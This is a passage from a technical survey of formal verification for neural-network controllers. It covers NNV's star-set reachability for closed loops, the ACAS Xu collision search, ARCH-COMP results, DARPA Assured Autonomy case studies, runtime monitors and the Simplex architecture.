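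NNV's developers distinguish the two kinds of verdict in their descriptions. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), they say the conformal method scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The distinction is less clear in the program's output, because NNV returns the same "holds" in both modes. Tumlin and colleagues therefore specify that if any step of an analysis uses the conformal method, the final verdict is probabilistic, with that step's coverage and confidence.

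## Verifying a neural network controller in a closed loop

All the verdicts so far, whether exact, approximate or probabilistic, concern a network that runs once. A network that steers a car or an aircraft runs over and over, and each output changes the next input. A *neural network control system* consists of such a network and the physical system it controls, called the *plant*. The loop usually works like this:

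1. Sensors measure the plant's state.
2. The network computes a control input from the measured state.
3. The plant evolves for a fixed time, the *control period*, while the control input stays constant.
4. The sensors measure the new state, and the loop repeats.

A proof about the network alone doesn't establish how the closed loop behaves. Suppose an object has position x on a line, and a network with two neurons sets its velocity to u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. A verifier can prove that the network always steers the object towards zero. If the controller holds each velocity for a period T, the next position is x + T·(−x) = (1 − T)x. With a period of 0.5, the object halves its distance from zero every time. With a period of 2.5, it overshoots to −1.5x and gets farther away with each period, even though the network and the proof are the same.

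### Linear plants and the shared variables

If the plant is linear, its state after one period is Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. NNV starts with a star set of states, c + Vα, and passes it through the network. The exact method returns one or more stars of control inputs, c_u + V_uα, whose constraints include those that the network's neurons added. Since both stars use the same α, NNV can add them point by point:

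A(c + Vα) + B(c_u + V_uα) = (Ac + Bc_u) + (AV + BV_u)α.

The result is again a star, with the same constraints as the control star. If the approximate method adds predicate variables for unstable neurons, V gets a column of zeros for each new variable.

In the example with T = 0.5, let x start between 1 and 2, so x = 1.5 + 0.5α with α between −1 and 1. The network's output is u = −1.5 − 0.5α, and the next position is x + 0.5u = 0.75 + 0.25α, which runs from 0.5 to 1. A method that stores only the ranges, 1 to 2 for x and −2 to −1 for u, must allow every combination, including x = 1 with u = −2, although the network never gives that output at x = 1.

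| Periods | Range of x with shared variables | Range of x with separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.875 |

The true range halves every period, while the range computed from separate ranges grows by half. After 50 periods the computed range would be about 640 million wide. The polyhedron method has the same weakness, and Tran and colleagues report that their 2019 star method for closed loops avoids it.

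In the exact method, the network can split each star in every period. If each star splits in two, there are about 10¹⁵ stars after 50 periods. To avoid this growth, NNV's over-approximate method replaces all the stars at the end of each period with the smallest box that contains them, then continues with that box as a single star. This preserves the relationship between state and control within a period but loses the relationships among the state variables from one period to the next.

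A weight on a frictionless spring illustrates the effect. With suitable units, its position and velocity form a point that moves around a circle, say by 45 degrees per control period. A square of starting states, with both values between −1 and 1, turns into a diamond after one period, and the smallest box around the diamond runs from −1.41 to 1.41 in both directions. Each later period enlarges the box by the same factor, so after eight periods the computed box is 16 times as wide as the starting square, although the true set is back where it started. Friction or a good controller shrinks the true set, which can outweigh this growth.

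### Nonlinear plants

The plant in most physical problems is nonlinear, and star sets can't represent its reachable states exactly. NNV computes the plant's reachable sets with CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich for analyzing differential equations. CORA uses zonotopes, so NNV has to convert between star sets and zonotopes in every control period.

1. NNV passes the star of states through the network and gets a star of control inputs. If it uses the approximate method, every unstable neuron adds error.
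2. It encloses the stars in zonotopes, which drops every constraint that links two predicate variables.
3. CORA computes a zonotope that contains all states the plant can reach by the end of the period. A nonlinear plant bends the set, so the zonotope has to be larger than the true one.
4. NNV uses the zonotope as the next star, which adds no error because a zonotope already is a star set.

The second step can lose precision. For the triangle in the section on star sets, the tightest zonotope with the same generators has twice the area. Passing the states and control inputs to CORA as two separate sets loses more precision, because CORA must then allow every combination of the two, as in the last column of the table. Tran and colleagues claim that the star method preserves the link between states and control inputs for linear plants only.

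The errors also compound. A larger set of states makes more neurons unstable, which enlarges the set of control inputs and, in turn, the next set of states. Splitting the starting set into small pieces reduces every source of error but requires more runs.

### The adaptive cruise controller

The NNV paper from 2020 tests both kinds of plant on a car that follows another car. The following car, the "ego" car, tries to drive at 30 meters per second but must keep a safe distance. A network with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons chooses its acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration γ, which obey

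ẋ = v, v̇ = γ, γ̇ = −2γ + 2a − μv².

Here a is the acceleration that the controller or driver commands, and γ follows it with a short delay. The last term represents friction, with μ = 0.0001.

In the test, the lead car suddenly brakes with a = −5. The distance between the cars must stay at or above 10 + 1.4·v_ego for the next five seconds, which is 50 control periods. The ego car starts between 30 and 31 meters along the road, at 30 to 30.5 meters per second, and the lead car starts between 90 and 92 meters. The initial distance is therefore at least 59 meters, and the required minimum is at most 52.7 meters. Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's starting speeds, from 24 to 30 meters per second, into six ranges, each 1 meter per second wide.

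They first removed the friction term, which makes the plant linear, and ran the over-approximate star method. NNV proved the rule for the three ranges from 27 to 30 in about 10 seconds each, and found violations in the three ranges from 24 to 27 in 18 to 19 seconds each. A simple calculation shows that the network caused these violations. If the ego car had copied the lead car's braking from the first moment, it would have stayed at least 3.7 meters beyond the required distance, even from the worst start with the lead car at 24 meters per second.

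With friction, NNV found violations in all six ranges, taking 278 to 372 seconds per range. The violations are real, because in each case at least one of 1,000 random simulations broke the rule. Tran and colleagues called the result surprising and attributed it to the network having been trained on the linear model. That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. At 30 meters per second, friction lowers a car's acceleration by only about 0.045, and it slows both cars. For this effect to make three safe ranges unsafe, the linear system must have been very close to breaking the rule, or the two analyses must differ in some other way.

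The cruise controller is now a standard test problem in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with the same car model, including friction, but different numerical values.

| | NNV paper, 2020 | ARCH-COMP, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's commanded acceleration | −5 | −2 |
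| Lead car's starting speed (m/s) | 24 to 30, in six ranges | 32 to 32.2 |
| Ego car's starting speed (m/s) | 30 to 30.5 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Starting distance (m) | 59 to 62 | 79 to 100 |
| Required distance at the start (m) | 52 to 52.7 | 52 to 52.3 |

All five tools that took part in 2025 proved the new version safe. JuliaReach took 0.6 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.5, CORA 3.1 and NNV 26.8. Immrax took less than 0.1 seconds, but on a slightly different loop. The four tools that took part in 2026 also proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

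These proofs don't contradict the violations NNV found in 2020, because the new version is much easier. The lead car starts faster than the ego car and brakes gently, so even a controller that never braked would pass. If the ego car kept driving at 30.2 meters per second, the distance after five seconds would be about 67 meters, and the required distance would be 52.3 meters.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

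The cruise controller is a single network, and its analysis starts from a small set of states. ACAS Xu switches among 45 networks, and an encounter can begin at almost any angle and speed. Earlier analyses with NNV and nnenum followed the closed loop forward from small sets of starting states. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) covered the whole operating range by computing backward from collisions.

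Several assumptions in the analysis favor the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. The system gives one advisory per second. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

The backward computation is feasible partly because the state consists of each aircraft's position and velocity along two axes, which gives eight variables. While the ownship turns at a constant rate, these variables obey a linear differential equation, so a single matrix maps the states at a given time to the states one second earlier. This map can be applied to a star set without error.

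The other is *state quantization*, which means rounding the state to a grid before the network sees it. All states in a grid cell give the network the same input, so one run gives the network's output for the whole cell. The method needs no triangle relaxations or neuron splits, and it works for a network of any size or type.

The search then goes as follows.

1. Cut the set of all collision states into small star sets, and note for each one which advisory was in force.
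2. Move a star back by one second under that advisory.
3. Find the grid cells that the resulting star overlaps. For each cell and each of the five possible earlier advisories, run the matching network, and keep the cell if the network really does give the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. If a kept cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the states in the kept cells. If no cell is left, nothing leads to this collision.

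Bak and Tran prove that if the search finds no path for any of the collision stars, the system with rounding is safe at the moments checked. If it finds a path, they replay it on the original networks, without rounding. If the replay ends without a collision, they halve one of the grid sizes and search again. They prove that repeating this ends either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

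Bak and Tran began with a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 stars. The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case the intruder comes into range and the system orders a turn at once, but the ownship is so slow that the aircraft still collide. They suggest that a longer range might fix this. In another case, which they found particularly concerning, the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turns it back into that path. The aircraft would not have collided without the system.

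A third case points to a flaw in how the networks receive their input. The intruder flies at only 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Both angles represent the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

Random testing finds some of these collisions but rarely the extreme ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. Most of these collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. In another 150 million encounters, where the altitudes converged, about one in 21 million ended in a collision. The fastest ownship in any of those collisions flew at 343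 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an ownship flying at 964.

Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran then restricted ownship speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. The search checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and proved the rounded system safe. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, which can give different advisories from the rounded ones near a boundary between two advisories. To get the guarantee, an engineer would have to install the rounding too, and Bak and Tran point out that the system would then behave like a large lookup table.

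The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly toward each other at 1,200 feet per second each, they come 2,400 feet closer between checks, so they could enter and leave the 500-foot zone undetected. Bak and Tran chose one-second checks for simplicity and note that standard methods for hybrid systems could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets. The collisions they found are valid regardless, since the aircraft were too close at the time of a check.

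Bak and Tran's method is also much faster than an earlier one on a similar problem. The earlier method took 227 processor-hours to prove safety at a single pair of speeds for HorizontalCAS, a simplified system with smaller networks. For the same pair of speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds, or about two processor-hours on their server. The earlier proof allowed for sensor error and pilot delay, but theirs did not.

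### Controllers that react continuously

A controller that updates more often can correct errors sooner, so engineers usually prefer a short control period. But with a shorter period, a verifier must compute more steps over the same time span, and each step adds error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) measured this effect on an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway.

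The state consists of the aircraft's distance p from the center line and its heading error θ. The aircraft rolls at 5 meters per second, so p changes at a rate of 5 sin θ. A network estimates p and θ from an 8-by-16-pixel grayscale picture, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. No one can list all the pictures a camera might take, so a second network produces the picture from p, θ and two variables that represent changes in the surroundings. Together, the two networks turn a state into a steering angle, and a verifier can handle them like any other network with a few inputs.

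ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the state space into 128 by 128 cells and computed, for each cell, which cells the aircraft can reach after one time step. A cell is safe if no sequence of these moves leads off the runway. They repeated the analysis for several update rates and then for a controller that reacts continuously.

| Updates per second | Share of cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
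| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |

The fall to zero comes from the method and is weak evidence about the aircraft. In a hundredth of a second, the aircraft moves at most 5 centimeters sideways. If the cells cover a strip 20 meters wide, each one is about 16 centimeters across. An aircraft near the edge of its cell can reach the next cell in one step, but the method doesn't track where in that cell it is. The method must therefore allow for an aircraft that crosses a whole cell in every step, at about 16 meters per second, about three times the aircraft's maximum sideways speed.

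For the continuous controller, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues fitted a linear function of the state to the network's steering in the region around each cell and added an interval to cover the approximation error. Replacing the network with this function turns the loop into an ordinary differential equation without sampling. CORA can then compute the reachable set with time steps of any convenient length, so the number of steps no longer depends on how often the controller acts.

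The 84 percent figure is not yet proven, because it holds only if the interval covers the network's output everywhere in the region. αβ-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute this for about 80 percent of the cells. Most αβ-CROWN runs hit the time limit, even after it was raised to 12 hours, and nnenum stopped with an error on most cells. In a few of the remaining cells, the network's output went about 5 percent beyond the bounds. Widening the intervals by 10 percent lowered the share of safe cells to 83 percent, and most of the checks remained undecided.

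They suspect the form of the property is the cause. The tools take bounds on the output alone, but here the permitted output depends on the input. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had to add a connection to the network that copies the input to the output before they could check the property with αβ-CROWN.

### ARCH-COMP and the tools today

ARCH-COMP has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019, and its two latest reports have first authors from Vanderbilt. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition. The organizers run all tools on the same server but do not rank them. The 12 test problems have not changed since 2024, partly because some are still unsolved.

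The five tools in 2025 were NNV, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. All except NNV returned in 2026, so the table shows NNV's 2025 results next to the others' 2026 results. "Refuted" means that the tool found a violation, and a dash means that the report lists no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
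| Cart with a rotating arm (3 cases) | 3 proved | 3 proved | 3 proved | 2 proved | 3 proved |
| Unicycle | proved | proved | proved | – | unknown |
| Vertical collision avoidance (8 cases) | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted | – | 3 proved, 5 refuted |
| Single pendulum | proved | proved | proved | refuted | proved |
| Double pendulum (2 cases) | 1 refuted, 1 unknown | 1 proved, 1 refuted | 1 proved, 1 refuted | – | unknown |
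| Airplane | refuted | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
| Attitude control | proved | proved | proved | unclear | unknown |
| Quadrotor | proved | proved | unknown | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – | unknown |
| Robot navigation (2 cases) | 2 proved | 2 proved | 1 proved | 1 proved | 1 proved |
| Pole on a cart | proved for a smaller starting set | unknown | – | – | unknown |

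CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 21 of the 23 cases, though CORA's count includes its cart-pole result, which used a smaller starting set. JuliaReach and NNV each settled 15. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute all of NNV's unknown results to its loose over-approximation.

NNV was also slower than other tools at proving the single pendulum safe. It cut the starting set into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds. JuliaReach needed 12 pieces and 11 seconds that year, and CROWN-Reach took 0.6 seconds. But NNV was faster than JuliaReach on one of the three cart problems, taking 25 seconds where JuliaReach took 232.

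The two strongest tools, CROWN-Reach and CORA, represent sets in ways that suit nonlinear plants better than star sets do. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output by linear functions of the state and inserts these bounds into *Taylor models* (polynomials with an error interval) of the plant's motion. This keeps the link between state and control even when the plant is nonlinear. CORA now uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which can have curved sides because their predicate variables may be multiplied together. NNV also used CORA for the plant, but its own part of the loop still uses star sets, which have flat sides.

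The results for immrax show that sampling the controller can affect the verdict as well as the difficulty of verification. immrax treats the controller as continuous, like the one in the taxiing study. On the single pendulum, the three other tools proved in 2026 that the sampled controller moves the pendulum into the permitted range within half a second. With the same network acting continuously, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in the table but as a proof in the text.

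How a network was trained also affects how hard it is to verify. The robot navigation problem has two controllers of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with a method that took whole sets of possible states into account. CORA proved the set-trained controller safe in 2.3 seconds and the other in 412 seconds. JuliaReach, immrax and NNV proved only the set-trained one safe.

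All the controllers in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The difficulty comes mostly from the loop. The controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, and the test lasts 10 seconds, so a verifier has to analyze 500 control periods, ten times as many as for the cruise controller. CORA did this only after shrinking the starting range of every variable to 40 percent.

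No tool has solved the docking problem, in which a spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit's nonlinear formula. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty. Its fastest and closest state has a speed of 0.396, and the limit there is 0.403, so an over-approximation that overestimates the speed by 2 percent already reaches the forbidden region. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which leaves a wide margin.

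## Case studies funded by DARPA and the Air Force

NNV's developers worked in Assured Autonomy, a program run by DARPA, the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on deciding which parts of a real vehicle to model before a verifier can start. These parts include sonar, cameras, motors and software. ARCH-COMP problems don't require this step because they already include a network file and a formula for the plant.

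### The Assured Autonomy program

DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy program on August 16, 2017, with Sandeep Neema as its manager. A popular proposal at the time was to accept a self-driving vehicle if its accident rate was no worse than a human-operated vehicle's. DARPA objected that measuring such a rate could take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation gives little confidence about rare disasters. It also considered existing safety standards inadequate because they assume that a system stops learning once it is in use. Teams had until October 19 to respond to the call for proposals, according to HigherGov's record of it, *Assured Autonomy* (2017).

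DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* program sought *continual assurance* for systems with *learning-enabled components*, parts whose behavior comes from training, such as an image classifier or a learned controller. Under the program's definition, engineers first establish provisionally, at design time, that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitor and update that conclusion while the system operates. DARPA wanted publicly available tools for both commercial and military designers.

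The first phase lasted 18 months. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) highlights three demonstrations.

| Domain | Evaluator | Research teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | taxi an aircraft along a centerline and around obstacles |
| Land | U.S. Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | drive a military off-road vehicle along a planned path and around obstacles |
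| Undersea | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University, University of Pennsylvania | inspect structures on the seafloor without a map |

### The ALC toolchain

Vanderbilt's contract was worth $7.4 million and ran from April 2018 to April 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*. Gabor Karsai led the project, and Taylor Johnson was one of four co-leaders. The project's main product, the ALC toolchain, is a set of programs for designing systems with learned components and collecting evidence that they are safe. Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019), in *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components*, used it to take an underwater vehicle through every stage of development.

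An engineer begins by drawing the system's hardware, software and messages as a block diagram. The toolchain then runs simulations under many conditions to collect data, trains the networks, and tests them in further simulations. For the underwater vehicle, the tests measured how far it strayed from the ideal path and whether the pipe stayed in the camera's view. The toolchain also records which data and settings produced each network, so an engineer can repeat any step.

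The results feed into an *assurance case*, a tree of claims in which evidence supports the lowest-level claims. For example, the claim that the vehicle does not hit obstacles might rest on three smaller claims: the controller steers a model of the vehicle clear of obstacles, the model behaves like the vehicle, and the sonar detects the obstacles. NNV can supply evidence for the first claim, while the other two need tests or monitoring. Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* describes NNV's use on both single networks and closed loops.

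The toolchain was publicly released on March 16, 2023, according to its GitHub page (AbLECPS, 2023). The release includes a complete software system for the BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle.

### The underwater vehicle

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, used NNV to check that a simulated underwater vehicle avoids an obstacle while inspecting a pipeline. The vehicle's sonar gives the distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach, which is how near the vehicle will come to the obstacle on its present course. A network trained by reinforcement learning turns these two numbers into four outputs. A fixed nonlinear function converts the outputs into a change of heading and a speed, and a conventional controller operates the motors.

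Manzanas Lopez and colleagues considered this loop intractable for reachability analysis, so they built a simpler version.

| Part of the simulated vehicle | What NNV analyzed |
|---|---|
| Sonar | a ReLU network with 7 hidden layers of 10 neurons, which computes both measurements from the positions of vehicle and obstacle |
| Learned controller | the same network, with 2 hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons |
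| Conversion to commands | a ReLU network with 3 hidden layers and 50 neurons in total |
| Motor controller and vehicle motion | a linear model with 8 state variables, fitted to recorded maneuvers |

The three networks have 184 hidden neurons. NNV computed the exact output set of each network and enclosed all the resulting states in a single box after every one-second step, so the result is an over-approximation. The property to verify was that the vehicle never comes within 2 meters of the center of a box-shaped obstacle with 1-meter edges.

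The distances in the next table follow from the published coordinates. The third column shows how close the vehicle would come to the obstacle's center if it kept its initial heading.

| Scenario | Distance at the start | Closest approach without a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 m | 8.2 m | proved; past the obstacle after 24 s |
| 2 | 49 m | 0.4 m | proved; past the obstacle after 30 s |
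| 3 | 17 m | 3.6 m | inconclusive after 11 s |
| 4 | 31 m | 3.7 m | proved; past the obstacle after 29 s |

The controller has to act only in the second of the four scenarios, because the vehicle is not on course to break the rule in the others. In the fourth, the controller turned the vehicle much farther than necessary and kept it at least 12 meters away. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that such behavior comes from the reward used in training and might be undesirable.

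The third result is odd, because the vehicle would have stayed outside the 2-meter circle if it had kept its heading. The controller may have turned it the wrong way, or the boxes may have grown too large. Another possible cause is the range of one starting variable, which the appendix gives as −0.0443 to 0.0441, about 440 times as wide as the others. The upper limit is probably a misprint for −0.0441, but if the program also used the wide range, that alone could explain the result.

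The proofs cover the linear model with its three networks, and they leave several gaps between it and the simulated vehicle.

- **Plant model.** In a validation run, the linear model's position differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 meters on average. The analysis does not include this error. It hardly matters in the fourth scenario, where the clearance was 12 meters, but it could matter wherever the model passes close to the 2-meter circle.
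- **Sensors.** The network that replaces the sonar works from the true positions, so the proof excludes noise and missed detections.
- **Conversion to commands.** The analysis includes no bound on the difference between the original function and the network that imitates it.
- **Operating range.** Each starting variable could vary by only 0.0001 in either direction, so each proof covers little more than a single simulated run.

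Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that the scenarios apply to any case with the same distance and closest point of approach, because the controller receives only those two inputs. This holds for the controller's first command, but the vehicle's response also depends on its eight state variables. Checking only once a second is a smaller problem, because at the vehicle's average speed of 1.5 meters per second, a straight path could cut at most about 15 centimeters into the circle between two checks. The researchers conclude that the method scales to real systems but report no computing times.

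*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) studies the same kind of vehicle but presents monitors that estimate, during operation, whether a proof's assumptions hold. A learned controller acts every two seconds and has to keep the vehicle between 10 and 50 meters from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The proof succeeds only for some distances and headings, and the monitors use imperfect sensor readings to estimate whether the vehicle is at one of them. The "real" vehicle was again a detailed simulator.

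### Emergency braking

NNV's star method for closed loops comes from a study of a car that has to brake for an obstacle. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) fitted a linear model to a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and validated the model with systematic tests. They used reinforcement learning to train a ReLU network to stop the car, then connected the network and the model in a closed loop.

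The property requires the *time to collision* to stay above a threshold that depends on the car's physical characteristics. The study's formula for this time includes distance, speed and acceleration and is nonlinear, so NNV first computes the reachable set of the car's states and then derives a set of possible collision times from it. If the time were simply distance divided by speed, d/v, NNV could check the rule d/v > τ directly on a star set as the linear inequality d > τv.

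Tran and colleagues also searched for the starting conditions from which the car is safe. They shifted the starting range of one variable at a time, with the others fixed, until NNV could no longer establish safety. They report that this found the entire safe region, while the older polyhedron method could not prove the property at all. If the search uses over-approximate sets, the car may still be safe somewhat beyond the point where the proof fails.

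The proof assumes that the car moves like the linear model and that the controller receives correct measurements. The loop contains no network that detects the obstacle, so the proof does not cover late or missed detections. The car model describes CARLA's physics, so a real car or a road with less grip would need its own model and a new analysis.

### Cameras and laser scanners

Neither of these loops contains a network that interprets raw sensor data. Karsai's slides describe an NNV test of such a network on its own, VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. The test used a known attack that shifts each pixel up or down in the direction most likely to cause an error. NNV proved that the classification stays the same for every attack strength up to 2 × 10⁻⁸. The proof took 574 seconds on one processor core and produced eight star sets. If the attack moves each pixel by exactly its strength,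 as it usually does, each pixel changes by less than a hundred-thousandth of a gray level. The result provides very little evidence of how the network would handle fog, darkness or an unfamiliar object.

The program's vehicle demonstrations relied on testing and monitoring instead. For the taxiing aircraft, the Berkeley team and its partners combined a design tool, VerifAI, with a safety method that detects unusual inputs and chooses a safe response. They tested the combination in a flight simulator and on a small aircraft. The aircraft went around an obstacle when one appeared, and when someone obscured the camera's picture, it stopped until it could continue safely. DARPA describes these technologies as "provably enhancing system safety", but it reports only a series of successful tests from the live exercise, without network sizes or error rates.

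HRL Laboratories came closer to a proof for perception. Its software sorts the points from a laser scanner into ground and obstacles. DARPA says the method satisfies mathematical correctness properties but does not list them. HRL also used a monitor that measures how far the vehicle departs from its model, and computer-checked proofs about models of the learned components.

Xenofon Koutsoukos's group at Vanderbilt developed monitors that estimate whether a new input resembles the training data, using the same statistical idea as NNV's conformal mode. Each input gets a score for how unusual it is, and its *p-value* is the share of calibration examples with a score at least as high. If 4 of 1,000 calibration examples score at least as high as a new image, its p-value is 0.004, and the monitor can raise an alarm.

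A single unusual image may occur by chance, so the monitor also combines evidence over time by multiplying the terms εpᵢ^(ε−1), where pᵢ is the p-value of the i-th input and ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 raises the product fivefold, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the product from 1 to 125. If the inputs are independent and come from the training distribution, the average factor is 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent.

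Consecutive camera images are not independent, however, so one version of the monitor uses a generative network to draw several independent samples for each moment. In Karsai's example, the training data covered rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the monitor had to detect heavier rain. An alarm means that the network is working outside familiar conditions, but the network's output can be wrong even without an alarm.

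Karsai also describes a small race car that steers directly from camera images. The toolchain checks the car's reachable positions while it drives, instead of verifying the network.

### ANSR and the Air Force grants

DARPA's later program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), also began under Neema. In Assured Autonomy, DARPA had mainly sought tools to check learned components. For ANSR, it sought new kinds of components that combine learning from data with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), the designs could start with prior knowledge and gain both statistical and symbolic knowledge through training.

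The link between ANSR and NNV is less well documented. In the NNV3 paper, Tumlin and colleagues credit DARPA contract FA8750-23-C-0518 but do not name a program. The "23" indicates fiscal year 2023, which fits a 2022 call for proposals but does not establish that ANSR funded the work. The paper also credits the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, without specifying which sponsor funded which work.

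The Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds basic research, supported the earlier work through grant FA9550-18-1-0122. The braking and underwater papers both acknowledge this grant, along with a DARPA contract and National Science Foundation grants. Neither paper states which sponsor paid for which part, so both case studies count as results of the Air Force grant and of the DARPA contract. The NNV3 paper lists no grant from the Air Force office.

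### Evidence of use

In January 2020, Neema said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. He named scalability, more hazard scenarios and robustness to changing environments as aims for the second phase. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) later collected the program's software, including the ALC toolchain and VerifAI, for other engineers to try. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a May 2022 entry from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, only summarizes the program's goals.

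None of these accounts reports that an NNV proof was used for a fielded vehicle or included in a certification file. Military users may not publish such a step, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that it never happened. The work closest to certification is *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), which starts from certification criteria and assembles an assurance case from a system's design documents and test evidence. Its example is a small car that must keep a minimum distance from the one it follows, and the paper names the ALC toolchain as the method's future platform.

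*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still uses the program's underwater vehicle as a case study to show how hard it is to assure a system that can observe only part of a harsh environment. Before engineers could use the underwater proofs in a certification file, they would need a guaranteed limit on the plant model's error, instead of the 0.6-meter average, and a model of what the sonar can miss.

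## Simplex and real-time reachability: checking a learned controller while it runs

The camera network that steers Vanderbilt's small race car has about 1.6 million parameters, far more than any controller in ARCH-COMP. Johnson's group checked each steering command while the car was driving instead of trying to prove the network safe in advance. A program predicts where the command could take the car, and another controller takes over if the predicted path touches an obstacle. Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*.

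Much of this work builds on the three-part *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that industrial and defense operators could install new control software without risking a failure.

- The **advanced controller** performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- The **safety controller** is simple enough to verify but usually slower or more cautious.
- The **decision module** chooses, in every control period, which of the two controls the plant.

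The idea also works outside control engineering. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting routine they don't trust and a slow one they have proven correct. A short program can check whether the fast routine's output is in order and contains the same items as the input, and run the slow routine if not. The final list is then always correct. Sha's 2001 paper on the design is titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

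### The recoverable region

Unlike a sorting program, which can discard a bad list, a car can't undo a bad command. A car moving at 20 meters per second toward a wall one meter away hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore uses the *recoverable region* R, the set of all states from which the safety controller can keep the plant safe from then on.

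Suppose the plant is in state x and the advanced controller proposes the command u. If the decision module accepts u, it can't reconsider until the next control period, T seconds later. Even then, the safety controller's command needs a reaction time τ to take effect. Let ξ(x, u, t) be the plant's state after t seconds under the command u. The decision module accepts u only if

ξ(x, u, t) ∈ R for every t from 0 to T + τ.

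If disturbances or measurement errors make several states possible, all of them must be in R.

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) sets two aims for the switching logic. The plant must never enter an unsafe state, and the advanced controller should stay in control as much as possible. Engineers can rarely compute R exactly, so they use a smaller region inside it. This keeps the plant safe, but the safety controller takes over earlier than necessary.

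### Computing the region in advance

The classical method uses a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that never rises while the safety controller is in charge. If the plant starts in the region where this number is at or below some threshold, it therefore stays in that region. If the region contains no unsafe state, it is recoverable. For a linear plant with linear safety limits, a standard optimization problem produces both a safety controller and such a region. According to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), there is no direct method for nonlinear plants or limits.

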